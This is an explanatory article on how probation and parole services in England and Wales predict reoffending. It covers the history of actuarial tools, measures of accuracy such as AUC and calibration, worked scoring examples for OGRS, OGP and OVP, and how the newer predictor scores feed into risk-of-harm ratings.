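# Predicting reoffending in probation and parole: OASys, machine-learning alternatives and how accurate they are

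## How reoffending is predicted and how a prediction is tested

Probation is supervision in the community, either in place of a prison sentence or after release from one. The Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess defined parole in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936) as "the conditional release under supervision of a person from institutional confinement" before the sentence expires. Both require officials to act on an estimate of what someone will do later. A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner, and a probation service decides how closely to supervise each person and which programmes to send them on.

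In England and Wales, His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service estimates the risk of five types of reoffending, from any offence to serious violence and sexual offences. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Ministry of Justice test of the service's scores, lists three uses for the estimates: managing risk, choosing who gets rehabilitative help, and setting the intensity of supervision. Much of the information used for the estimates comes from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), in which staff record a person's circumstances. A wrong estimate can leave a dangerous person with little supervision or keep a harmless person in prison.

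### Judgement, structured judgement and fixed rules

An official who relies on unaided judgement picks out the facts that seem to matter, weighs them by experience and comes to a view. Indeterminate sentences, which set no exact release date, gave American parole boards wide discretion to work this way in the twentieth century (Harcourt, 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). In Minnesota, a 1911 rule required board members to consider a prisoner's conduct in prison, past history, character, crime and likely behaviour after release. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, pointed out that the rule set no weights for these factors, so nobody could tell how the board got from the file to the decision.

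In structured professional judgement, a trained assessor rates each factor on a set list against written criteria, then decides the overall level of risk without a formula. Probation officers in England and Wales rate Risk of Serious Harm (RoSH) this way, from low to very high.

An actuarial instrument also removes discretion from the final step. It turns recorded facts about a person into a risk score by a fixed statistical rule, so two officers who enter the same facts get the same score. HM Inspectorate of Probation, which inspects the service in England and Wales, places the general move from unaided judgement to actuarial scales in the 1970s, though the idea is half a century older.

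Burgess published the first instrument of this kind for parole in 1928. According to Vold, Burgess used the files of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois institutions, 1,000 from each, to classify them on 21 factors, including offence, criminal record, work record, age and punishments in prison. Burgess then calculated how often people in each category had violated parole. At Joliet prison the overall violation rate was 28.4%. It was 44.4% among men with no work record and 12.2% among men with a record of regular work. A man scored one point for each factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than the prison as a whole, so the highest possible score was 21.

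Burgess found that no single factor predicted parole violation well, but the total score did. Of the 68 Joliet men with 16 points or more, one (1.5%) violated parole, compared with 22.7% of the 110 men with 11 points and 19 (76%) of the 25 men with four points or fewer.

Vold had several objections. Every factor counted the same, though some mattered more than others. The categories also overlapped. Under "social type", the same man could be a hobo, a drunkard and a ne'er-do-well, so a second clerk might well have classified him differently. And no one had yet tested the method on new cases. Vold did so with 1,192 men paroled in Minnesota, splitting them into an "operating" group and a "control" group of almost equal size. This was an early form of testing a rule on people whose records were not used to make it.

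Illinois began using such tables in 1933. The parole board received the violation rate for each applicant's group, along with a psychiatrist's report, the applicant's criminal history and their plans for a job and a home. It also heard the prisoner in person. Burgess warned the board against using the rate too mechanically, because a man from the group with a 1.5% violation rate might still violate parole.

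### Do fixed rules predict better than people?

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared mechanical rules with clinicians' judgement in 1954. In all but one of 20 studies, the rules did about as well as clinicians or better. The evidence was weaker than many researchers supposed when they came to treat the question as settled. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) re-examined nine systematic reviews and the 46 studies of unaided judgement behind them. They rated 41 of the 46 as having a high risk of bias. In 19 of them, the researchers had no actual risk judgement to test, so they inferred one from a legal decision, assuming that anyone recommended for release had been judged safe.

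*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a later review by members of the same team, included only studies that compared a tool directly with unaided judgement. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, the tools were significantly better at predicting violent, sexual and any offending, and they were still better after the team allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This is the best evidence on the question, but it concerns the tools' total scores, so it supports adding up the items on a list more directly than it supports the overall rating an assessor gives after reading the list.

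The evidence is less one-sided when structured professional judgement is compared with actuarial instruments. A 2009 review of sexual reoffending found that actuarial instruments improved on unaided judgement more than structured professional judgement did, though few studies had compared the two methods directly. A 2011 review of 68 studies, summarised in Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal*, found that the two methods predicted violence about equally well.

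### From points to probabilities

Most later instruments replace Burgess's equal points with weights that a computer estimates from past cases. The usual method is logistic regression, and according to Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, tools of this type became widespread in the UK and elsewhere from the 1990s. The analyst writes each factor as a number: age in years, the count of previous convictions, 1 for unstable housing and 0 for stable. The instrument multiplies each factor x by its weight b and adds the results to a starting value:

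z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The sum z can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so a further step squeezes z into that range:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A z of zero gives a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as z rises and 0% as z falls. The computer looks for the weights that make the known outcomes of the past cases most probable.

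In an example with invented weights, z starts at −0.5, rises by 0.1 for each previous conviction and by 0.5 for unstable housing, and falls by 0.04 for each year of age over 18. A man of 28 with eight convictions and unstable housing has z = −0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 60%. If he finds a stable home, z drops to −0.1 and the probability to 48%. His convictions are a static factor, which supervision cannot change, and his housing is a dynamic factor, which it can. The housing weight reflects only an association between unstable housing and reoffending in past cases, so it does not prove that a stable home would keep this man from reoffending.

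A 60% predicted chance of reoffending means that, if the instrument is accurate, about 60 of every 100 men with the same recorded facts will reoffend. The instrument cannot identify which 60. Ugwudike stresses that such instruments predict for groups, while courts and officers apply the results to individuals.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool gives 480 of 1,000 people a 60% chance of reoffending within two years and the other 520 a 25% chance. The cut-off for high risk lies between these two scores, so the 480 count as high risk. Two years later, 450 of the 1,000 have reoffended. The base rate, which is the share of a population that reoffends in the stated period, is therefore 45%. Craik and colleagues found almost the same rate among 81,258 people who began community sentences or left custody under supervision in the second half of 2018, of whom 45.07% had a proven reoffence within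 two years.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 315 | 165 | 480 |
| Low risk | 135 | 385 | 520 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Of the 550 people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 165 as high risk. This share, 30%, is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of people labelled high risk who went on to reoffend, which was 315 out of 480, or 66%. The two are easy to confuse because the same 165 people count in both, as part of the 550 who did not reoffend and as part of the 480 labelled high risk. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had labelled high risk, which was 315 out of 450, or 70%.

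All of these figures depend on where the cut-off lies, unlike discrimination, which in statistics means how well the scores rank people who reoffend above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie counting as half. Here, the chance that the reoffender has the high score and the non-reoffender the low one is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the chance of a tie is 0.42. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, where 0.5 would be chance and 1 a perfect ranking.

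Craik and colleagues call values from 0.639 to 0.713 acceptable, from 0.714 to 0.784 good, and anything higher excellent. These labels are generous, since a tool at the bottom of the "good" band still ranks the person who did not reoffend as the higher risk in more than a quarter of pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. Burgess's points at Joliet reach about 0.79 on the same measure, but they were tested on the men whose records had been used to set them, and a rule usually does worse on new people.

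Calibration is a separate measure of how closely the predicted rate matches the actual rate. The tool in the example predicted 288 reoffenders in the high group and 130 in the low group, a total of 418, or 41.8%. The actual rate was 45%, so the residual (actual minus predicted) is +3.2 percentage points, which means the tool underpredicted reoffending.

A tool can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score in the example would leave people in the same order, so the AUC would stay at 0.70, but the tool would predict that 20.9% reoffend when 45% do. Giving all 1,000 people a score of 45% would remove the residual but lower the AUC to 0.5. An official deciding whom to see first needs a tool that discriminates well, but an official who treats a score as a probability, or uses the scores to forecast how many people will reoffend, also needs it to be well calibrated.

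A residual is hard to interpret without the base rate. If a tool predicts that 45% of people will reoffend and 46% do, the error is minor. If it predicts 2% and 3% reoffend, the residual is still one percentage point, but there are 50% more reoffenders than predicted. Craik and colleagues therefore judge calibration by the ratio of the actual odds to the predicted odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. They treat miscalibration as negligible when this ratio is between about 0.8 and 1.25. The first tool, with a ratio of 1.04, would count as well calibrated. The second, at about 1.5, would count as moderately miscalibrated if the sample were large enough to rule out chance.

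Acting on a prediction can also produce a residual. In Illinois, parole officers received the tables too, and Burgess described their job as stopping a predicted failure from coming true. At one institution, violations were then 40% lower than predicted. Part of the gap arose because the board had chosen more of the good risks, but after a correction for that, violations were still 18.8% lower. Better supervision could explain this remaining gap, but so could an outdated table, and the residual alone is not enough to distinguish them.

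### When the offence is rare

Suppose the tool ranks people as well as before, with 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else above the cut-off, but the outcome is now something that only 2% of people do. That is close to the rate of serious reoffending in Craik and colleagues' study, where 2.13% of people had a proven serious violent or sexual reoffence within two years.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
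|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 14 | 294 | 308 |
| Low risk | 6 | 686 | 692 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The AUC is still 0.70 and the false positive rate still 30%. Precision has fallen from 66% to 4.5%. For each person with the high-risk label who commits a serious offence, 21 others carry the label and do not. The reason lies in the formula for precision:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

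When the base rate is very low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a modest share of 980 people is far more than a large share of 20. For the label to be right half the time while the tool still catches the same 14 people, the false positive rate would have to be 1.4% instead of 30%. Staff could lower the false positive rate by raising the cut-off, but the tool would then miss more of the 20.

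The overall share of correct labels is not a useful measure here. The tool labels 700 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a rule that called everybody low risk would label 980 correctly but find none of the offenders.

The ranking is still informative, because people in the high group commit a serious offence about five times as often as people in the low group (4.5% against 0.9%). That difference is a fair reason for officers to spend more time on the high group, but a much weaker reason to keep any one person in it locked up.

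### What counts as reoffending

Both tables depend on knowing who reoffended, but researchers can count only proven reoffending, because official records contain only convictions and cautions. Craik and colleagues counted offences that people committed within two years and that led to a conviction or caution. They took their data from the Police National Computer in November 2022, which gave the police and courts roughly two further years to finish the cases. A burglar whom the police never catch is counted as not reoffending, so actual offending is higher than any of these rates, and some people counted as false positives did reoffend. The records also reflect where the police choose to look and whom they choose to look for.

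The choice of outcome can reverse a study's conclusion. Vold recounts a 1915 study of 38,593 parolees from 18 American states, of whom officials had reported 17.4% as violators. Its author concluded that 80% of paroled men became law-abiding citizens. In 1930 Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck published a study of 510 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory, whom they had traced for years after parole ended, and reported that 80% had not reformed. The studies covered different men, but they also differed in how long and how carefully they looked for reoffending. Vold called the earlier conclusion "utterly unwarranted", because a man with no reported violation may still have offended during parole or may reoffend after it ends.

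People who return to custody make reoffending harder to measure. Someone whom the probation service recalls to prison in the first month, perhaps for missing appointments, has had only one month to reoffend in the community instead of 24. Suppose this happened to 100 of the 1,000 people in the first table, and none of those 100 had yet reoffended. The reoffending rate is 45% (450 out of 1,000) if the analyst counts them as people who did not reoffend, and 50% (450 out of 900) if the analyst leaves them out. If they had stayed free, the rate could have been anything from 45% to 55%. Because people recalled to prison are seldom those with the lowest risk, counting them as people who did not reoffend would make a good tool look worse than it is.

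Statisticians call such cases censored because the follow-up stops before the outcome is known. Craik and colleagues treated people as censored from the day they received a standard recall or a prison sentence for something other than the offence under study. They ignored recalls of only two or four weeks. In their test of scores for any reoffending, 9.62% of people were censored, half of them within 31 days. The share was higher for serious reoffending, at 19.76%, because a prison term for a lesser offence also cuts the follow-up short.

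To keep these people in the test, Craik and colleagues measured discrimination with Harrell's C-index, a version of the AUC that takes account of time. It has the same scale and almost the same meaning, which is the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher score than someone who reoffended later or not at all. It only counts pairs in which it is known who reoffended first. A man who goes to prison for burglary after six months without violence can be compared with people who reoffended violently within those six months, because he is known to have lasted longer than they did. He isn't compared with people whose violence came later, because nobody knows whether he would have been violent by then.

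## OASys: what officers record and how the scores are calculated

Probation officers in England and Wales had a statistical score, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), before they had a national assessment form. The first version, written mainly by the statistician John Copas, dates from 1996, and staff scored it by hand. A revised version followed in 2000. Taylor explained in *Predicting Reconvictions for Sexual and Violent Offences* (1999) that it used a few facts about a person's background and criminal record to estimate the chance of reconviction within two years.

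An officer cannot tell from such a percentage whether drink, debt or homelessness lies behind the offending. The Home Office, which then ran both prisons and probation, developed OASys to record these circumstances and link them to a plan. *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (Moore, 2015), by the service's own researchers, reports that the Home Office ran three pilots between 1999 and 2001, and that prisons and probation areas across the country adopted the system between 2001 and 2005.

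The largest revision came in August 2009, when the service introduced a shorter version of the form and two new scores, the OASys General reoffending Predictor (OGP) and the OASys Violence Predictor (OVP). By March 2014 the national database held almost seven million assessments of more than a million people. Analysts could therefore build and test scores on samples far larger than Burgess's 3,000 parolees.

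### What an assessment contains

The officer starts with the person's criminal record and an analysis of the current offence, including whether the person understands its effect on the victim. Ten sections on the person's life follow:

- accommodation
- education, training and employment
- financial management
- relationships
- lifestyle and associates
- drug misuse
- alcohol misuse
- emotional wellbeing
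- thinking and behaviour
- attitudes

The officer scores most questions 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means a significant problem, though some allow only 0 or 2. Under accommodation, for example, the officer records whether the person has no fixed address and rates the home's suitability, permanence and location. Under drug misuse, the questions include how often the person uses their main drug, whether they have ever injected and how motivated they are to stop. Each section also has a box for evidence, where the officer can note strengths such as a supportive family.

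Eight of the ten sections produce a score for "criminogenic need", meaning a problem that contributes to offending and could change. Financial management and emotional wellbeing do not, although one question about psychiatric treatment counts towards OVP. The relationships section has a need score but does not count towards the 2009 versions of OGP and OVP.

In a separate part of the form, the officer judges the risk of serious harm (RoSH) to children, the public, known adults and staff, and gives the RoSH rating. The person being assessed can fill in a questionnaire about their own life. The officer then writes a sentence plan, which sets out how to address the person's problems, and a plan for managing any risk to others.

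The statistical rule is fixed, but many of its inputs are officers' opinions, and two officers can easily disagree about something like a man's temper. Officers may also lack information or time. In an online survey of more than 1,000 staff that Moore includes, half of the prison assessors and 29% of the probation assessors said they did not always have enough information to complete an assessment. Over half of all respondents disagreed that they usually had enough working hours for the task.

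### Who gets a full assessment

The service uses OASys mainly for people who pose more risk. Under the rules Moore sets out, officers had to complete an OASys assessment if they had 15 days to prepare a court report. If the report was due the same day or within five days, they needed only an OGRS score and a short screening for serious harm.

After sentencing, probation staff assessed everyone above the lowest of four supervision tiers, except some people in the second tier whose only requirement was unpaid work. Prisons assessed all prisoners aged 18 to 20, and older prisoners serving at least 12 months. Some received the full assessment, which the service now calls layer 3, and others received a "standard" version with fewer questions.

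The version of OASys used determines which scores a person can have. Staff can calculate OGRS for everybody because it needs only the criminal record. In 2015 both the full and the standard version produced an OVP score, but by 2024 Craik and colleagues listed OVP as requiring the full version, so a large proportion of people on probation had no score for violence in general. Researchers can also learn less about OVP and OGP, because they have few full assessments of low-risk people on which to test them.

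### OGRS: age, sex and criminal record

*OGRS 3* (Howard, Francis and colleagues, 2009) describes the third version of the scale, which probation staff had used since February 2008. OGRS3 estimates the chance of proven reoffending within one year and within two. It uses five facts: age at sentence, sex, current offence, age at first sanction and number of previous sanctions. A sanction is one occasion on which a person is convicted, cautioned or given an equivalent such as a final warning, however many offences it covers.

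The number of sanctions means little without the time over which they accumulated. Eight convictions in five years suggest a more active offender than eight in thirty. Every version of OGRS therefore includes a measure of speed, named the Copas rate after the scale's first author, though the exact formula has changed each time. Moore gives the one in the fourth version, OGRS4, for general reoffending:

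Copas rate = ln( number of sanctions / (age at current sanction − age at first sanction + 26) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the number of sanctions includes the current one. Someone with eight sanctions, the first at age 16 and the latest at age 28, has a rate of ln(8/38), or −1.56. If the first had come at 22, the rate would be ln(8/32), or −1.39, which means a higher predicted risk.

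Adding 26 years stops a very short record from producing an extreme value. Without the added years, a teenager with three sanctions in a single year would appear to offend several times faster than a man with 20 sanctions in 30 years. The logarithm also moderates the rate, because over the same number of years, going from four sanctions to eight raises the rate by as much as going from eight to 16.

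Because OGRS3 uses only static factors, a man who gives up drinking and finds a job keeps the score he had at sentence.

### The two 100-point scales

OGP and OVP combine the officer's answers with the criminal record. OGP predicts offences that are neither violent nor sexual, and OVP predicts non-sexual violence. In the 2009 versions, OGP1 and OVP1, up to 60 points come from static factors and up to 40 from dynamic ones.

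| Factor | Maximum points in OGP1 | Maximum points in OVP1 |
|---|---|---|
| Static factors | 60 | 60 |
| Failure to understand the offence's impact | 0 | 4 |
| Accommodation | 5 | 4 |
| Employment | 5 | 6 |
| Activities that encourage offending | 5 | 0 |
| Drug misuse | 15 | 0 |
| Alcohol misuse | 0 | 10 |
| Current or pending psychiatric treatment | 0 | 4 |
| Thinking and behaviour | 5 | 0 |
| Temper control | 0 | 6 |
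| Attitudes | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Among the dynamic factors, drugs carry the most weight in predicting non-violent offending, and alcohol in predicting violence. The static part of OGP1 is the OGRS3 score rescaled to 60 points. OVP1 has its own static part, which counts violent and non-violent sanctions separately.

OVP's definition of violence includes assault, homicide, threats, harassment, robbery, public order offences, possession of a weapon and criminal damage other than arson. Howard (2013), in *Developing the Actuarial Prediction of Violent and Sexual Reoffending*, justified this grouping by examining how much violence each type of offence involved and whether the same risk factors predicted it. None of the earlier definitions of violent reoffending that Howard examined included ordinary criminal damage. A 45% score on OVP means a 45% chance of a conviction or caution for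 any offence in OVP's definition, which could be breaking a window. It is therefore not directly comparable with a 45% score on a tool that counts only attacks on people.

Howard and the psychologist Louise Dixon derived OVP from the records of 15,918 people and published it in 2012. They used assessments from 2002 to 2004 and fitted an ordinal logistic regression, which handles ordered outcomes, so one model could cover violent reoffending within 12 months and within 24. They converted the weights into points, compared three simplified scales with the raw regression, and tested the result on assessments from October 2004 to September 2005.

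The developers of OGP1 and OVP1 gave dynamic factors a larger share of the points than the regression supported, while checking that this reduced accuracy only slightly. In a later follow-up in Moore's compendium, each static point in OVP1 raised the likelihood of violent reoffending at any given moment by about 8%, with the other factors held equal, compared with about 5% for each alcohol point and 3% for each temper point. Failure to understand the offence's impact carries four points but had no useful association with violence. The 60/40 split of points therefore understates how much of the prediction comes from age and criminal record.

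The advantage of dynamic points is that they can fall. Howard and Dixon (2013), in *Identifying change in the likelihood of violent recidivism*, followed 196,493 people through repeated assessments. Scores on five of OVP1's seven dynamic factors changed in 6% to 15% of successive pairs of assessments, and the other two seldom changed. Scores fell more among people who did not reoffend violently than among those who did, and predictions based on the latest assessment were better than those based on the first. This is good evidence that changes in the scores help predict violent reoffending, though it cannot show that help with drinking or housing caused the lower reoffending. The small number of changes is harder to interpret, because some officers submitted a series of assessments in which many answers never changed.

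### Scoring one man

Suppose an officer assesses a man of 28 who has just begun a community sentence for assault. He is unemployed, lives in temporary and rather unsuitable housing, drinks heavily at weekends and sometimes loses his temper. The officer's answers, which are invented, give these dynamic points on OVP1:

| Factor | Officer's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the offence | Understands it | 0 of 4 |
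| Accommodation | No fixed address 0, suitability 1, permanence 2, location 1: total 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Employment | Unemployed 2, work history 1, skills 1, attitude to work 0: total 4 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Alcohol | Current use 1, binge drinking 2: total 3 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Psychiatric treatment | None | 0 of 4 |
| Temper control | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Attitudes | Pro-criminal attitudes 0, supervision 1, society 1, motivation 1: total 3 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
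| Total | | 18 of 40 |

Answer scores convert to points proportionally, with rounding. Alcohol is worth up to ten points, so someone with three-quarters of the maximum answer score gets 7.5, which rounds to 8.

If the man's age, sex and record give him 30 of the 60 static points, his total is 48. Moore's conversion table is based on 220,997 initial assessments, after which 30% of people had a proven violent reoffence within two years. In the table, scores from 48 to 53 correspond to rates of proven violent reoffending of 27% to 33% within one year and 40% to 49% within two. About 28% of people in the sample scored 48 or more.

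If he stops drinking and the officer changes both alcohol answers to 0, his total falls to 40 and his two-year figure to between 20% and 29%. The result can also change if officers disagree. A second officer who rated his binge drinking 1 instead of 2 would give him five alcohol points, making his total 45 and his two-year figure 30% to 39%.

The example took the static points as given. Moore publishes the complete regression for a later version of the general score, OGP2, so it is possible to follow the same man's criminal record all the way to a percentage. OGP2 predicts proven reoffending of any type within two years. The man has eight sanctions, the first at 16. He has no partner and uses no drugs, and the officer scores him 1 for impulsivity, for problem solving and for activities that encourage offending. The weights below are the published ones for men:

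| Term | Calculation | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 6.777 |
| Age | −0.5119 × 28 + 0.01595 × 28² − 0.000224 × 28³ + 0.00000113 × 28⁴ | −6.051 |
| Current offence: violence | | −0.084 |
| Number of sanctions | −0.0012 × 8 | −0.010 |
| Copas rate | 0.8017 × ln(8/38) | −1.249 |
| *Static factors and starting value* | | *−0.617* |
| Suitability of accommodation | 0.0923 × 1 | 0.092 |
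| Unemployment | 0.0838 × 2 | 0.168 |
| Activities | 0.1440 × 1 | 0.144 |
| Alcohol | 0.0543 × 3 | 0.163 |
| Impulsivity, temper and problem solving | 0.0792 + 0.0641 + 0.0929 | 0.236 |
| **Total (z)** | | **0.186** |

The logistic formula from the previous section turns a z of 0.186 into a probability of 55%. With no dynamic problems, z would be −0.617 and the probability 35%.

The formula uses four age terms because risk does not fall by the same amount every year. They reduce z by about 0.8 between the ages of 18 and 28, but only by about 0.3 between 28 and 38. The number of sanctions has almost no weight of its own, since the Copas rate already includes it. For people with only one or two sanctions, the formula replaces the Copas term with a fixed deduction, which is 2.66 for a first sanction.

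OGP2 also has a term for time spent in the community without a proven reoffence. After 12 months, it lowers this man's z by 0.470, which takes the probability from 55% to 43% if his other answers stay the same. OGRS3, OGP1 and OVP1 lack this term, so they overstate the risk of people who have already gone a year or more without reoffending.

### Risk of Serious Recidivism

Most reoffending is not serious, and neither OGRS nor OVP distinguishes a serious assault from a minor one. Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) estimates the chance of a seriously harmful offence within two years. Analysts chose which offences to count using criteria such as death, an injury serious enough for a conviction of wounding or grievous bodily harm, abduction, sexual contact, and aggravated burglary in a home. They left out cruelty to children because statistical scores are poor at identifying who will commit it.

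RSR adds three percentages, for serious non-sexual violence (SNSV), contact sexual offences, and offences involving indecent images of children. The last two come from the OASys Sexual reoffending Predictor (OSP), which applies to men with a history of sexual offending. For a woman with such a history, RSR instead adds a flat 1 in 193, or about 0.5%, to her score. For everyone else, RSR is the SNSV score.

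If a man's three percentages are 2%, 1.5% and 0.5%, his RSR is their sum, 4%. This slightly overstates his chance of committing at least one such offence, because he could commit more than one type. The error hardly matters when the percentages are this small. If the three risks were independent, the exact figure would be 3.95%.

The SNSV part is a logistic regression with two versions. The brief version uses age, sex, current offence and criminal record, including a Copas rate. The longer version adds dynamic factors similar to those in OVP and further questions about past violence, and requires a full OASys assessment. Both give the same average score over a large group, but someone with several dynamic problems will score higher on the longer version than on the brief one, and someone with few problems and little history of serious violence will score lower. Scores on both versions fall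 with each month spent in the community without reoffending.

Officers see the total and, where they apply, the two OSP risk levels, but not the SNSV percentage separately. The service groups the totals into three bands: low (under 3%), medium (3% to 6.89%) and high (6.9% and over). About 93 of every 100 people at the bottom of the high band are not expected to have a proven serious reoffence within two years.

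Less has been published about RSR than about the other scores. Moore lists the factors in the SNSV part but not their weights. From 2014 to 2021 the probation service used RSR to help decide whether the public service or a contracted company would supervise each person. Craik and colleagues note that nobody had published a study of its development or validation before theirs in 2024.

### Does OASys use machine learning?

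Howard describes the OASys Violence Predictor (OVP) as a logistic regression model with rounded results, and Moore's account of its successor shows that analysts did much of the work by hand. It is therefore misleading to call the scores described here AI, as campaigners and some press reports have done.

OGP2's developers converted its regression into a 100-point scale by dividing the amount each factor could change the regression score, z, by the total range. The question about activities that encourage offending could change z by 0.29 out of 7.23, or 4%, so it received four points. The developers then adjusted the points to make them easier for officers to follow and closer to the earlier scale. A draft of the new violence score gave heroin and methadone strongly negative weights, which implied that these drugs made violence less likely, so the developers removed both and ran the model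 again.

The weights are also fixed, so a new conviction changes the convicted person's score but not the formula. The OGRS3 weights come from data on people who entered the dataset in the first three months of 2002, and the OVP1 weights come from assessments made between 2002 and 2004.

OASys does not retrain itself or find its own patterns in officers' notes. Its scores count as machine learning only if the term covers any rule whose weights a computer estimates from past cases. That definition includes logistic regression, along with much ordinary statistics from long before the term became common. Using a simpler method doesn't make the scores fair, because a fixed regression built on convictions and cautions reproduces any bias in whom the police caught, just as a more complex model might.

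### Which versions are in use

Craik and colleagues give the position in 2024, when the service used eight of the twelve instruments that the Ministry of Justice had developed:

| Outcome | In use in 2024 | Developed but not introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | OGRS3 | OGRS4/G, OGP2 |
| Neither violent nor sexual | OGP1 | None |
| Violence, broadly defined | OVP1 | OGRS4/V, OVP2 |
| Serious reoffending | RSR, two versions of SNSV and two OSP scores | None |

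OGRS4 has a general form, OGRS4/G, and a violence form, OGRS4/V, which would give a violence score to people without a full assessment. The ministry's analysts built OGRS4, OGP2 and OVP2 using data on people from 2005 to 2008. According to Craik and colleagues, the service did not introduce them because of pressure on operational resources. In 2013, Howard and Dixon had described both OGP and OVP as helping to set levels of supervision. OGP1 remained on the system, but the service no longer based any procedure on it. The score in use for general reoffending in 2024 therefore contained no dynamic factors. Craik and colleagues suggested introducing the unused scores or developing new ones to fill these gaps.

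Outside casework, statisticians use OGRS4/G to adjust national reoffending rates for adults, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (July 2026). The adjustment is needed because raw rates would differ between two periods if the people sentenced in one had longer criminal records, even if sentences worked equally well. This group-level use does not mean that officers have replaced OGRS3 with OGRS4/G when assessing individuals.

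The service plans to replace OASys with Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). OGRS3 need not change, since it uses only the criminal record. But the dynamic weights are tied to specific questions and answers. If ARNS changes the questions on drinking or temper, analysts will have to show that the old points still fit the new answers, or estimate new ones. The same applies to strengths, which officers now describe in the evidence boxes and which earn no points in OGP1 or OVP1.

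## How probation officers and the Parole Board use the scores

By March 2026, His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) had replaced the scores described so far with a new set, which officers still calculate in OASys. Its current manual on rating harm, *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2026), gives the new names and bands.

| New score | Proven reoffending it predicts, within two years | Earlier counterpart |
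|---|---|---|
| All Reoffending Predictor (ARP) | Any offence | OGRS3 |
| Violent Reoffending Predictor (VRP) | Non-sexual violence, broadly defined | OVP1 |
| Serious Violent Reoffending Predictor (SVRP) | Serious non-sexual violence | SNSV |
| Sexual Reoffending Predictor (SRP), two scales | Sexual offences by men with a history of them | OSP |
| Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP) | Serious violent or sexual offences | RSR |

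Each non-sexual score has a brief version, which uses only static factors, and an extended version, which adds dynamic ones. Officers can therefore get a violence score for someone who has not had a full assessment, which was not possible with OVP1 in 2024. They can also get a general score that includes dynamic factors, which OGRS3 never included.

The bands for serious reoffending have moved as well:

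| Band | VRP | CSRP | Band for the same percentage under RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–29% | Under 1% | Low |
| Medium | 30–59% | 1–2.99% | Low |
| High | 60–79% | 3–6.89% | Medium |
| Very high | 80–99% | 6.9% and over | High |

A man with a score of 4% was medium risk under RSR but is high risk under CSRP, although his estimated chance of a serious reoffence is the same. In June 2023 the average CSRP score among people supervised in the community was about 1.6%, and most scored less than that.

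Suppose the 28-year-old man from the previous section has admitted the assault and is waiting for his sentence. His scores, invented for this example, are 45% on VRP and 2.4% on CSRP, both in the medium band.

### At court

The court may ask the probation service for a pre-sentence report. Under HMPPS's *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026), the member of staff who writes it calculates the scores and assesses the risk of serious harm. After an interview, they should use the extended version of CSRP whenever possible because it is more reliable. A full ten-section assessment is no longer needed at this stage, according to the February 2026 update to HMPPS's *PI 05/2014* (2026), the standing instruction on allocating cases.

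No score fixes the man's sentence. The scores inform the report, its author decides what to propose, and the court decides what to impose.

If the court sentences a defendant without a report, staff use a stand-alone calculator for ARP, CSRP and any SRP score. In England they also enter an "indicative" RoSH level, without screening for serious harm. HMPPS dropped the screening in these cases because it took a long time and had limited value when nobody had interviewed the defendant. The officer who takes over the case must review the indicative level and set the actual one. If court staff update the case-management system before they lock the OASys record, an old and possibly wrong risk level can overwrite the new one.

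If the person were sentenced to prison, an automated rule would use the scores and the RoSH level from existing records to assign them to normal or enhanced resources. The rule runs again whenever a relevant record changes, without anyone having to answer questions. This is the step where the scores come closest to determining an outcome on their own, although the officer's own rating is also an input.

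### The RoSH rating

Serious harm means a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery is likely to be difficult or impossible. HMPPS tells officers to begin with the scores that indicate harm (CSRP, SRP and VRP). Officers then consider what raises or lowers the risk in the case, judge how soon harm might happen, and choose one of four risk levels.

| RoSH level | Meaning | Score band that normally goes with it |
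|---|---|---|
| Low | No current evidence that serious harm is likely | Low |
| Medium | Could cause serious harm, but unlikely to without a change in circumstances | Medium |
| High | Serious harm could happen at any time | High or very high |
| Very high | Serious harm is more likely than not to happen imminently | High or very high |

An officer may choose a different risk level from the one in the last column but has to explain why the score is too high or too low. The man would start at medium, and the officer would look for facts that the formula cannot use, such as a threat he has made or a former partner he keeps trying to contact.

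The CSRP score is sometimes a poor starting point for assessing risk. It does not cover child neglect or extremist offences. A person's record may also understate their offending, because a plea bargain reduced a serious assault to a minor conviction or because convictions abroad are missing. Analysts do not yet have enough data to test how well CSRP predicts non-fatal strangulation, because it only recently became a separate offence.

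Officers can also count the same fact twice. Heavy drinking already raises the extended scores, so an officer who moves the man from medium to high because he drinks gives his drinking more weight than the data support. HMPPS acknowledges that officers will consider many of the dynamic factors already in the formula, and asks them to be clear about what the score leaves out.

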